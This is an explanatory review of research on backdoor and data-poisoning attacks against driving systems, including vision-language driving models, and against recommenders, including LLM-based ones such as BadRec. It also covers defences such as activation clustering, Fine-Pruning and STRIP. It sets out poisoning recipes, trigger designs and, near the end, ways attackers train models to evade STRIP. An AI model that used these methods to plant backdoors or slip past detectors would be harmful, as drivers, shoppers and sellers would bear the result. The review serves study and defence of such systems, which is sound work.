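Zhang and colleagues ran a physical test with a JetBot, a small open-source robot, on an indoor model road. A simple program kept the robot centred between the lanes that the backdoored LaneATT model detected. The robot drove along a straight stretch at 1 km/h, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it left its lane. They tested two camera angles, one of them at two light levels, with 20 runs for each combination.

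| Condition | Level camera | Camera tilted down | Level camera, bright light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean road and lens | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mud stickers on the road | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Dirt on the lens | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Unlike the tests with the Apollo car and the ground vehicle, these 180 runs give a success rate for a vehicle in motion. But the low speed makes the attack much easier. At 1 km/h, a robot takes 36 seconds to cover 10 metres, so there is plenty of time for an error to push it out of its lane. The mud stickers were also the size of an A4 sheet, which is large on a model road.

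The researchers did not repeat the runs with a lane detector that had no backdoor. Dirt on a lens can interfere with any camera, so some of the 49 failures with a dirty lens may be unrelated to the backdoor. The lens attack would still be the harder one for tracking software to catch, because the dirt stays in every frame. But a driver would have more time to notice that the car keeps drifting, and some cars might warn of a blocked camera.

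### Lidar and combined sensors

Many cars add lidar to their cameras, and its distance measurements could in principle expose a camera's mistake, depending on when the software combines data from the two. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* describes early fusion, which merges the sensor data before a model interprets them, and late fusion, which interprets each sensor's data separately and then combines the conclusions. Some designs mix the two. Late fusion produces a separate lidar result that can contradict the camera's. In early fusion, the same model processes data from both sensors, so a backdoor in that model can affect the joint result.

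*BadFusion* (2024) attacks detectors that combine camera and lidar data, using a trigger in the camera picture alone. Poisoned training makes the trigger change the three-dimensional object positions that the detector outputs. An attacker who alters a camera picture does not have the lidar scan from the same moment, so the method uses the picture to estimate where the laser points would fall. *BadFusion* reports much higher success than earlier attacks with camera triggers. This result undermines the assumption that a second sensor always provides an independent check.

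*BadFusion* criticizes triggers aimed at lidar itself as easy to detect and impractical on a real road. *MOBA* (2025) partly agrees, noting that earlier physical triggers reflected too few laser points to work reliably at different angles and distances. Its trigger is a material chosen for how its surface reflects laser light, and the attacker poisons the training data with a simulation of that reflection. Whether the attack works on a road depends on how closely the simulation matches the real surface. *Mirage* (2026) presents a lidar backdoor whose poisoned training examples all have correct labels.

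An emergency brake needs data that the backdoor cannot affect, so a combined camera and lidar model is also a poor basis for one. In the OpenPilot simulations, emergency braking prevented 19% of the accidents caused by a wrong distance when it used the affected data, and 100% when it used independent data. An extra sensor is not enough if the software relies too heavily on the camera, as when a Tesla with radar braked for a projected pedestrian.

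### Other vehicles as triggers

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), the trigger is the way another car drives rather than an object at the roadside. A prediction model uses the recent paths of all nearby vehicles to estimate their future ones. In the paper's example, an attacker's car brakes in a particular way, and the model then predicts that a third car, driving straight on, will change lanes. The self-driving car therefore plans for a lane change that nobody intends to make.

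More sensors would not help here, because the attacker really does brake. Camera and lidar data both show the braking, and the error arises only in the model's prediction. That prediction should become less plausible as the third car continues straight on, but the self-driving car may already have braked or swerved by then.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* recommends that developers inspect the training data by hand. The attack in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) would be hard to spot this way, because its poisoned examples look like natural driving and have correct labels.

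*Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a controller meant to reduce traffic jams. An earlier experiment with real cars had shown that when people drive in a circle at a steady speed, small differences between them can grow into waves of braking and accelerating. One automated car can smooth out these waves by carefully adjusting its speed. The researchers trained the car's controller by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards for smoother traffic.

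The trigger is a combination of the speeds and positions of the surrounding vehicles. An attacker can create it by driving the car ahead in a certain way. To plant the backdoor, the researchers recorded what the clean controller did in many situations, added records that paired trigger combinations with harmful accelerations, and retrained the controller on all the records. They kept the trigger values close to those of genuine traffic so that the added records would not stand out.

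They designed two attacks:

- In the congestion attack, the automated car is travelling fast with a human driver close behind. The trigger makes it brake sharply. The person behind reacts late and brakes harder still, which starts a wave that travels backwards through the traffic. Because the wave moves away from the attacker, its source is difficult to identify.
- In the insurance attack, the attacker's car is going too fast for the gap in front of it and has to brake. The trigger makes the automated car accelerate instead of slowing down, so it hits the attacker's car from behind, and the attacker claims compensation.

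In the insurance attack, the gap shrinks only once the trigger is active, so the trigger stays active until the crash. The attack would therefore pass a check that requires several consistent readings.

Wang and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, on circuits with one and two lanes. The backdoor could cause both congestion and crashes. When the trigger was absent, it reduced the controller's performance by at most 1%. On a real road, an emergency brake with its own sensor is designed to prevent the kind of collision that the insurance attack needs, but it would not stop the congestion attack, in which the car brakes too much.

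*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) extends the idea to end-to-end driving agents that learn from recorded driving instead of by trial and error. The trigger is a set of paths driven by several vehicles, which the attacker specifies in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. For example, one car might have to overtake before another slows down. The paper adds a training step meant to stop the backdoor from reacting to anything but the exact paths. This makes accidental activation less likely, but the attacker has to coordinate several drivers fairly precisely. The work was done in simulation, which the paper presents as a step towards real-world use, so it doesn't show that people could drive these paths accurately enough in traffic.

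### Driving models that answer in words

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. The system sends the model a camera image and prompts it for the safe action, and planning software turns the answer into precise commands. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They assume the attacker is the company that supplies the model and has full access to its weights.

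The attack started with 3,000 front-camera frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. An image-editing model added a trigger object to each frame, such as a balloon, a football or a traffic cone. The clean driving model described the safe action, and a separate language model rewrote that description to recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

Training used each edited frame together with its original and a normal answer. The loss was

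α · (loss on edited frames) + (1 − α) · (loss on original frames)

Values of α between 1/6 and 2/3 worked best. Without the originals, the model recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of ordinary frames, which any test would have revealed.

On 1,000 other nuScenes frames, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 89.5% of those with an added balloon and 1.1% of those without. Other triggers were less reliable, such as a fire hydrant, which had a success rate of 57.8% for the same action. In most cases, the attack succeeded less often on MiniGPT-4, where its highest success rate was 78.7%.

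The often-quoted 92% comes from 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. It shows that a model trained on edited pictures can respond to the real object. For cones and footballs, the paper reports rates of 65% and 70% from 25 photographs each, but neither rate is possible with 25 photographs, so only the balloon result is safe to quote.

Ni and colleagues call this a physical attack, but they tested it on single photographs and recorded frames, not in a vehicle or a driving simulator. In a real car, the planning software would still have to accept the recommendation to accelerate with a pedestrian ahead. Even then, an independent emergency brake could stop the car.

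Retraining the model on 3,000 clean frames reduced the backdoor's success rate with the football trigger to almost zero. Ni and colleagues argue that a company that buys its model from a supplier would not have the resources to do this, because it takes about as much effort as training the model for driving. That is plausible for a small firm, but 3,000 frames is a small number for a carmaker that collects its own driving data.

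Later studies use triggers that blend into a street better than a balloon. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with text triggers that work across languages. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, it reports an average success rate of 90% on DriveVLM-Large and no false activations. The success rate measures the model's answers, not crashes. Anyone can spray graffiti on a wall, but a text trigger also requires a way to get words into the car's instructions, which is much harder for a stranger.

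*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts what the road will look like in the next moments. A separate module uses the prediction to choose the car's path. The attacker adds a small share of poisoned video sequences to the data a developer uses to adapt the world model. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, so the path module plans no evasive action.

*BadDreamer*'s attacker does not change the path module or the driving actions in its training data, so a developer who inspected only those would find nothing wrong. The attack succeeds when the planned path no longer avoids the hazard. A wrong path is closer to causing an accident than a wrong sentence is, but the car has not yet moved along it. An emergency brake that takes its own measurement of the distance to the obstacle would not depend on the predicted video, and the attacker cannot alter the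 car's decision software to disable the brake.

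## Recommendation: hidden triggers that promote items

A bad recommendation is less dangerous than a steering error, but outsiders can influence a recommender's training data much more easily. Developers collect the pictures that train a lane detector, while a recommender learns from what its users do, and almost anyone can become a user.

### How a recommender ranks items

The training data is a record of interactions such as views, clicks, purchases and ratings. Many recommenders use it to compute an embedding for each user and each item. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, describe a basic method, matrix factorisation, which predicts the interest of user u in item i as

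r̂_ui = p_u · q_i

where p_u is the user's embedding and q_i the item's. If a user has the embedding (1, 2), a thriller with (0.5, 1.5) scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and a cookbook with (2, 0.5) scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the thriller ranks higher. Training adjusts the embeddings to make this sum small over all recorded interactions:

Σ (r_ui − r̂_ui)² + λ · (Σ |p_u|² + Σ |q_i|²)

Here r_ui is what the user actually did, such as a rating. The second part keeps the embeddings from growing too large, which helps the model generalise.

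Nobody checks these records one by one, the way a person might check the label on a picture of a stop sign. If a new account buys two books, the system counts the purchase as evidence that both appeal to the same reader, so the account holder has added training data without breaking into anything.

Researchers measure exposure and hit rate. Exposure is the share of users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the attacker's item. Hit rate shows how well the recommendations predict what users choose, so it serves as the measure of clean accuracy. Some papers use HR@20 for exposure and others use it for hit rate, so their figures are easy to confuse.

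### Fake accounts and fake visits

The oldest way to promote an item is to create fake accounts that imitate the tastes of the intended customers and rate the item highly. The recommender then offers the item to real people with similar tastes. This is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because the item ranks higher all the time, without a trigger. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to recommenders built on language models, combining altered item text with fake behaviour to raise a target item's exposure.

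The best-known test on live websites is from 2017. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists of the type "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build such a list by counting co-visits, which occur when someone views two items in the same browser session. On some sites, visitors without an account count too. The similarity of items i and j is

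s_ij = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

where w_ij is the number of co-visits and w_i and w_j are the items' total views. In the design that YouTube had published, f simply multiplies the two totals.

Suppose a popular video has 10,000 views. The fifth video on its list has 1,000 views and 40 co-visits with it. The attacker's video has 500 views and no co-visits. A script now opens the popular video and the attacker's video together m times. The attacker's video takes fifth place when

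m / ((10,000 + m) · (500 + m)) > 40 / ((10,000 + m) · 1,000)

The factor 10,000 + m cancels, which leaves m > 0.04 · (500 + m), so 21 fake co-visits are enough. If the attacker's video already had 5,000 views, the attacker would need 209, because the formula gives higher scores to items with fewer views. YouTube's design therefore excluded videos below a minimum number of views.

Yang and colleagues report that they used one ordinary computer to promote 20 videos on YouTube within three weeks. On average, each video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. They also report successful attacks on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These product tests show that fake visits could change what real customers saw. However, the YouTube figures count places on lists, not clicks or sales, and they describe the recommenders of 2017.

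Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Xing and colleagues that used forged web requests to insert false visits into one victim's history. It worked on YouTube, Amazon and Google search but, unlike fake co-visits, was hard to carry out on many people at once. To defend against fake co-visits, Yang and colleagues suggest that sites show a range instead of an exact view count, which considerably weakened the attack in their simulations. Hiding the counts altogether would probably not be enough. In a simulated shop with 100,000 items, an attacker who could see only the recommendation lists and the number of reviews still achieved almost a third of the exposure that full knowledge of the system allowed.

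This is targeted poisoning, because the attacker selected the popular video in advance and that video is the entire input to the list, rather than something added to an input. One could still argue that the popular video is a trigger, since the attacker's video appears only beside it.

### A string in a product's title

Recommenders built on language models offer a convenient place for a trigger, because they read the titles of the items. The prompt lists what a user has watched or bought and a set of candidates, and the model answers with one candidate's title. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, present an attack on these systems called BadRec:

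1. The attacker adds a string, such as "5v", to the titles of several items.
2. The attacker creates fake users, who click on random items or copy a real user's history.
3. Each fake user then chooses an item with the string in its title.
4. The platform trains its model on the real and fake records together.

The fake users' histories have nothing in common, so the only reliable pattern in their choices is the string. With t for the string, the trained model should behave as follows:

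- If no candidate's title contains t, it recommends what suits the user.
- If a candidate's title contains t, it recommends that candidate to everyone.

Ning and colleagues describe a scenario in which an employee of the platform plants the backdoor and sells the string to retailers. A seller with fake accounts might also be able to plant it from outside. The string works on any item, including products that did not exist when the model was trained. With ordinary promotion, the attacker has to poison the data again for each new product.

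The main test used LLaRA, a recommender that combines item embeddings with titles, and fake users made up 1% of the training examples. The table shows the results when the trigger was a short character code, "U+0D2E", at the end of the title. The researchers carried out the attack by adding this code to the title of a randomly chosen candidate.

| Dataset | Hit rate, clean model | Hit rate, backdoored model | Marked item chosen, clean model | Marked item chosen, backdoored model |
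|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 47.5% | 50.4% | 7.4% | 99.2% |
| ML1M (films) | 41.1% | 47.4% | 1.1% | 95.7% |
| Steam (games) | 40.5% | 43.9% | 3.0% | 99.5% |

The hit rate here is the share of valid answers that match the user's actual next choice. It is slightly higher with the backdoor, but this may be partly chance, since the percentages for LastFM and ML1M are consistent with test sets of only about 122 and 95 cases. The effect of the trigger is far too large to be chance. A word ("Ethereal") and a short sentence worked about as well as the code as triggers.

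BadRec therefore meets both conditions for a backdoor. A clean model barely reacts to the string, so the string is not an adversarial example.

The attack also succeeded in a second test, on TALLRec, a recommender that answers only yes or no. The researchers poisoned one of the 16 training examples, or about 6%, so the often-quoted 1% figure applies only to LLaRA.

Both experiments are tests on datasets, and both favour the attacker by starting with the marked item already among the candidates in the prompt. A shop with millions of products cannot fit them all in one prompt, so an earlier step has to pick the candidates, and the string may not affect that step. On a platform that trains on ten million examples, the attacker would also need about 100,000 fake ones to reach one per cent.

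The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists backdoors in item text as a major threat to these recommenders, separately from attacks that rewrite an item's description to promote it. Defenders have one advantage over those who protect cameras, because they can read the item title containing the trigger before it reaches the model.

Ning and colleagues use this in their defence, P-Scanner, a language model that reads each title and removes items whose titles seem to contain something out of place. They trained it on Netflix film titles to which a second language model had added invented triggers. The second model learned to produce more of the triggers that P-Scanner missed. They compared P-Scanner with seven existing defences, including one that rewrites every title. The table shows the results on Steam, the largest of the three test sets, with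 the trigger at the end of the title.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, titles rewritten | Attack success, P-Scanner | Hit rate, no defence | Hit rate, titles rewritten | Hit rate, P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 99.5% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 41.8% |
| Word | 99.6% | 77.5% | 25.0% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Sentence | 99.4% | 32.6% | 4.5% | 43.0% | 33.4% | 40.9% |

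P-Scanner was clearly the best defence on this dataset, but an ordinary word is much harder to detect than a character code. On LastFM, the attack using a word still succeeded 51.7% of the time. A real attacker would presumably choose a word that looks natural in a title. The scanner also removes some legitimate items, which lowers the hit rate by 2 to 4 points on Steam and by more than 9 points on LastFM when the trigger is the character code. Much of this harm would fall on sellers whose products have unusual names.

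Instructing the recommender to watch for altered titles had almost no effect. A backdoored model has learned to treat the trigger string as a sign of a good recommendation rather than of tampering.

### One fake user as the trigger

Other recommenders do not read titles and use only the network of users and items, with a link for each interaction. Every user and item repeatedly updates its embedding from those of its neighbours. In LightGCN, a common model of this kind, one update is

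new h_v = Σ h_u / √(d_v · d_u), summed over the neighbours u of v

where h is an embedding and d the number of links. An item with four links gives a weight of 1/√(4 × 5) = 0.22 to a customer with five purchases, but only 1/√(4 × 20) = 0.11 to one with 20. After several rounds, a customer's influence reaches people who have never bought the same thing.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, use a single fake user as the trigger, linked to all 20 items that the attacker wants to promote. A small neural network computes the fake user's embedding from the average embedding of those items. It trains together with the recommender to minimise

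L = α · L_trigger + β · L_limit + γ · L_rec

The first term rewards the model for ranking the 20 items above similar ones for a chosen group of users when the fake user is present. The second keeps items of this type in roughly their normal position, so they do not disappear from people's lists before the attack. The third is the ordinary training objective. The attacker later activates the backdoor by adding the fake user to the network.

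In the table, "dormant" means the backdoor is in the model but the fake user is absent. The baseline is AutoAttack, an earlier promotion attack that needs 10% fake users and uses no trigger.

| Dataset | Target users reached, AutoAttack | Target users reached, one fake user | Share of their top 10 taken by target items, one fake user | Hit rate, clean | Hit rate, dormant | Hit rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
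| Yelp | 81% | 100% | 71% | 34.1% | 33.7% | 32.5% |
| Gowalla | 87% | 99% | 92% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon books | 82% | 99% | 87% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| MovieLens | 85% | 100% | 89% | 76.1% | 74.8% | 73.2% |

Li and colleagues put the loss of recommendation quality at about 5% or less, measured in percentage points. On Amazon books, the drop from 20.1% to 17.1% removes 15% of the correct recommendations. The target users' lists must get worse by more than the average, since the attacker's items fill seven to nine of their first ten places. An attacker who wanted to avoid complaints would have to promote fewer items.

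This attack is also a backdoor, because the promotion begins only when the trigger, the fake user, appears. Without the fake user, the model shows items of the promoted type slightly less often than a clean model does (on Yelp, an exposure of 10.0% compared with 11.8%).

Needing only one fake user is less impressive than the comparison with AutoAttack implies. AutoAttack only adds accounts, whereas Li and colleagues' attacker trains the recommender and sets the fake user's embedding directly. Someone who opens an account on a real platform can choose what to click on, but the platform computes the embedding. The attack therefore suits a company that supplies the recommender, not a seller who can only open accounts. All four tests used stored data. Li and colleagues did not test a defence and left detection to future work.

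### IndirectAD and its trigger item

*IndirectAD* considers an attacker who lacks such access and can only create accounts. Mao and colleagues say that earlier promotion attacks typically needed fake accounts for more than 1% of the user base, or more than 10,000 on a platform with a million users. They aim to use only 0.05%, or 500. Their method borrows the idea of a trigger from *BadNets*, so it is a useful test case for what counts as a backdoor.

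The attacker wants to promote a target item to customers it does not suit. To do this, the attacker finds a second item that is easier to promote to them, which Mao and colleagues call the trigger item, and has the fake accounts interact with both. Recommenders treat items that often occur together as related, so the trigger item's appeal helps promote the target.

In a hypothetical bookshop, 100 people have bought a detective novel and four others have bought a book of poems. One common measure of how closely two items are related is the number of shared buyers divided by √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second). These two books share no buyers, so the measure is 0. Ten fake accounts then buy both, which raises it to 10 / √(110 × 14) = 0.25. A thriller with 50 buyers, 20 of whom also bought the novel, scores 20 / √(110 × 50) = 0.27 with the novel. The poems now appear almost as closely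 related to the novel as the thriller does, and the shop may recommend them to the novel's 100 real buyers. If the ten accounts had bought only the poems, the measure would still be 0.

To choose the trigger item, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on public data from the same platform and makes one small attempt to promote each candidate i. The best candidate is the one with the largest drop in the attack's loss:

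ΔL(i) = L(before the attempt) − L(after the attempt)

The attacker then adjusts the other interactions in the fake profiles to minimise

α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger

so that the profiles promote both items at once. The main tests used α = 0.5. Checking all 20,679 books as possible trigger items took 3.4 hours. Checking only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the exposure.

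Mao and colleagues tested three types of recommender. The results below are for WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation. The number of fake accounts was 0.1% of the number of users in the attacker's half of the data. "Direct attack" is an earlier method that uses fake profiles without a trigger item.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Exposure, no attack | Exposure, direct attack | Exposure, IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
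| Amazon Books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon Arts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

These figures are the percentages of intended customers whose top 20 recommendations included the target. The results for Amazon Books are all multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests a group of about 1,050 people. In that case, ten fake accounts were enough to get the book into the top 20 for 12 of them. That is far less than the near-total control BadRec achieved over its short lists of candidates.

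The MovieLens gains are hard to separate from chance. With no attack, the film's exposure under WRMF was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in another. IndirectAD reached 6.20% when the attacker had only one fake account, but its gain over 5.82% was smaller than the difference between the two no-attack results.

IndirectAD's advantage over the direct attack also varies. Two experiments on Amazon Books targeted randomly selected users, with the same recommender and share of fake accounts. The direct attack reached an exposure of 0% in the first and 0.31% in the second, while IndirectAD reached 0.40% and 0.74%. With half as many fake accounts in the second experiment, the two methods reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the variation between runs.

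Mao and colleagues tested two ways of finding the fake accounts and scored each by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector, "Catch the Black Sheep", never scored above 0.22, which means it consistently rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that the detector does not flag the fake accounts, but a defender who knew about the pattern could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

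The second detector looks for unusual pairs of items in a profile. Its AUC was 0.72 when every fake account had interacted with both the trigger item and the target. When only 30% had, the AUC fell to 0.61, but exposure also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. The researchers acknowledge that a real platform would also look for bots and suspicious registrations, and that their results do not show the attack would get past those checks.

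The evidence does not show that IndirectAD creates a backdoor. In the bookshop, a backdoor would promote the poems to people who have bought the novel and leave everyone else's recommendations alone. Showing this would require comparing the same customers' lists with and without the trigger item in their history. Mao and colleagues instead count exposure over all the intended customers, whether or not they have interacted with the trigger item. The attacker's stated goal is to reach as many of them as possible, and the promotion does not have to stay inactive for customers without the trigger item.

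The trigger item takes effect during training, when it links the target item to customers' tastes. IndirectAD is therefore best described as data poisoning that promotes an item indirectly. Some of the promotion may well depend on a customer having the trigger item in their history, but recommendations from an unpoisoned system also depend on the items in a customer's history.

### A bestseller as the trigger

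A newer paper, *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), comes close to making the missing comparison. It studies an attack on generative recommenders, which produce the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. The attacker picks a popular item as the trigger and wants the system to recommend the target item right after a customer interacts with the trigger.

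In a first experiment, the researchers poisoned two models by adding fake histories equal to 1% of the training data. One model's fake histories contained random items followed by the target, while the other's also included the trigger just before the target. The researchers tested both models on histories that end with the trigger and measured how much more often the target appeared in the top 10 than with a clean model.

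| Dataset | Rise in exposure, target only | Rise in exposure, trigger then target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.1 points | 43.3 points |
| Amazon office products | 0.0 points | 33.5 points |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1.3 points | 9.8 points |

Adding the target to many histories did almost nothing by itself, so the effect comes from the learned link between the trigger and the target. The full method also queries the recommender to choose which items come before the trigger, looking for ones that are common in its recommendation lists and make it likely to recommend the trigger next. Zhang and colleagues report that this improves the attack by up to 16.3 points over competing methods while preserving recommendation quality for histories that do not end with a trigger.

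This attack fits the definition of a backdoor much better than IndirectAD does, because it depends on an item that can follow many different histories. Unusually for a backdoor, customers, not the attacker, present the trigger whenever they buy the bestseller. This brings the attacker more traffic but also makes the behaviour easier to find. A shop could check what its system recommends after each of its most popular products, but it could not try every string that might appear in a title.

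## Finding and removing backdoors in devices

A shop can read its own item titles and check what its system recommends after each bestseller. The owner of a door camera usually cannot see the data that trained the face model or open the model itself. What defenders can do about a backdoor therefore depends on what they hold:

- A manufacturer that trains its own model has the training data, and can search it for poisoned examples.
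- A company that buys or downloads a model has only the finished model, but can search it for a backdoor or retrain it if it has some clean examples.
- The owner of a camera, payment terminal or car has only the running device, and can at most observe what goes in and what comes out. The device often has little memory or computing power to spare for extra checks.

### Clustering activations to find poisoned data

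A backdoored network gives the same label to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a yellow note on it, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) find the poisoned pictures by looking for this difference in the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the values the network computes just before it scores the labels.

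1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations.
3. Group the pictures by the label the network gives them.
4. Compress each picture's activations to ten numbers.
5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres among the points so that each point lies near one of them.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

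The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to label the pictures left out. If l pictures keep their old label and p pictures get the most common other label, the score is l / p, and a score below 1 suggests poison. Suppose the cluster holds 100 pictures labelled as speed limits, and the new network labels 5 as speed limits and 80 as stop signs. The score is 5 / 80, or about 0.06, and the defender also learns that the attacker started from stop signs.

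Another test, which takes less computation, compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean groups tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a group with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. This test assumes the attacker poisoned less than half of the pictures under a label.

Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% were poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the activations hold information that is harder to get from the pixels. On traffic signs, clustering the activations was 100% accurate with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor in the traffic sign model with 10% or less, so this result does not show how well the method detects smaller amounts.

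Repairing the model then takes fairly little training. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 passes over those digits, compared with 80 passes over all the data to train from scratch. The error rate on a mixture of clean and stamped digits fell from about a third to at most 1.6% for any digit.

All of these triggers were digital and easy for a network to learn. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean pictures are hard to separate in this way when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering could not detect triggers that happen to work on untampered models. That failure matters less for a check of training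 data, because those weaknesses did not come from poisoned examples.

### Pruning idle neurons

A company that bought its model has no training data to cluster. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a repair that needs only the model and some clean examples. It relies on the observation that some neurons respond to the trigger but are mostly inactive on ordinary pictures.

1. Run clean pictures through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds.
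2. Remove the least active neurons, a few at a time.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by a set amount.
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean pictures, which is called fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor in place, because training on clean pictures barely changes the neurons that those pictures do not activate. Pruning can remove those neurons, but on its own it fails against an attacker who expects it and puts the backdoor into neurons that clean pictures also activate. Fine-tuning changes these shared neurons, so combining the two methods covers a weakness of each.

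*Fine-Pruning* reports that the combination completely disabled most backdoors that aimed at a particular label. It was less effective on a traffic sign model with a backdoor meant only to cause errors. Attack success there fell from 99% to 29%, and from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning, but both remaining rates would be unacceptable in a car.

Chen and colleagues object that pruning reduces accuracy and requires clean data that the defender can trust. The need for data is a serious problem for a small company that bought a model because it had no data of its own.

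### STRIP, a check on the running device

The owner of a device cannot inspect the model's training data or prune the model, but may be able to check each input. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a trigger's strength to detect it. A trigger that works on every picture should also work when another picture partly covers it.

1. Make N copies of the incoming picture.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture, chosen at random.
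3. Run the blended pictures through the model and record the probability it gives each label.
4. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are.
5. Reject the original picture if the average is below a threshold.

If the model has M labels and gives label i the probability y_i, the entropy of blended picture n is

H_n = −Σ y_i · log₂ y_i, summed over the M labels

and the entropy of the incoming picture is the average

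H = (1/N) · Σ H_n, summed over the N blended pictures

In an invented example with N = 3, the input is a clean picture of a ship. For the first blend, the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. For the second, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 1. For the third, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47. The average is 0.99. If the same picture carries a trigger for "horse", the model gives every blend a probability of 0.99 for horse and 0.01 for another label, so each entropy is 0.08 and the average is also 0.08.

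To set the threshold, the owner calculates H for many clean pictures and picks a value that only a small share of them fall below. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean pictures had an average entropy of 0.97, and a threshold of 0.28 rejected 1% of them. With that threshold, STRIP would accept the clean ship and reject the one with the trigger.

STRIP's formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, although the idea behind the method is to check whether the label changes from one blend to the next. If a model labelled a harmless picture's blends a cat, a truck and a frog, each with high confidence, the entropy would be near zero and STRIP would reject the picture. This matters little as long as the model's predictions for blended pictures are uncertain, as they were in these experiments.

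Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each trigger. When set to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every triggered picture in the traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 tests. It missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits that had a small square as the trigger, so the paper's claim of a miss rate below 1% holds only as an average over the tests. At a 1% false alarm rate, a door that 500 people use every day would wrongly reject about five of them each day.

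The delay STRIP adds depends heavily on the hardware. With ten blends, it added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that a small traffic sign network needed for one picture on a data centre graphics processor, which handles ten pictures at once almost as quickly as one. A cheap processor may have to handle them one after another. If it needed 50 milliseconds per picture, ten blends would add half a second, which is tolerable at a door but not in a moving car.

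STRIP also needs the probabilities for all the labels. Many devices report only a decision, and a modern face extractor outputs an embedding instead of probabilities, so somebody would have to adapt the formula. The manufacturer is in a better position than the owner to add such a check.

### Attackers who know about the check

Gao and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by training a model to give random labels to blended pictures that contained the trigger. Clean and triggered pictures then had similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels. An owner who measured this entropy before using the model would notice that something was wrong.

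*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes that clue by adding terms to the training objective that keep the entropies of both clean and triggered pictures close to those of the original model. The attack gets past the check with only small losses in performance. The trigger worked on 95.16% of pictures, compared with 99.97% without the added terms, and clean accuracy fell from 99.12% to 97.36%. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP also failed to detect a backdoor built into the structure of the network, although that test used only 20 pictures.

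A simpler way to evade STRIP is to use a trigger that works only on certain kinds of input, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs. Such a trigger suits an attacker who wants to misdirect cars at one type of sign. STRIP's blending can hide the stop sign, so the trigger stops working and the predictions vary as they would for a clean picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not effective against these triggers.

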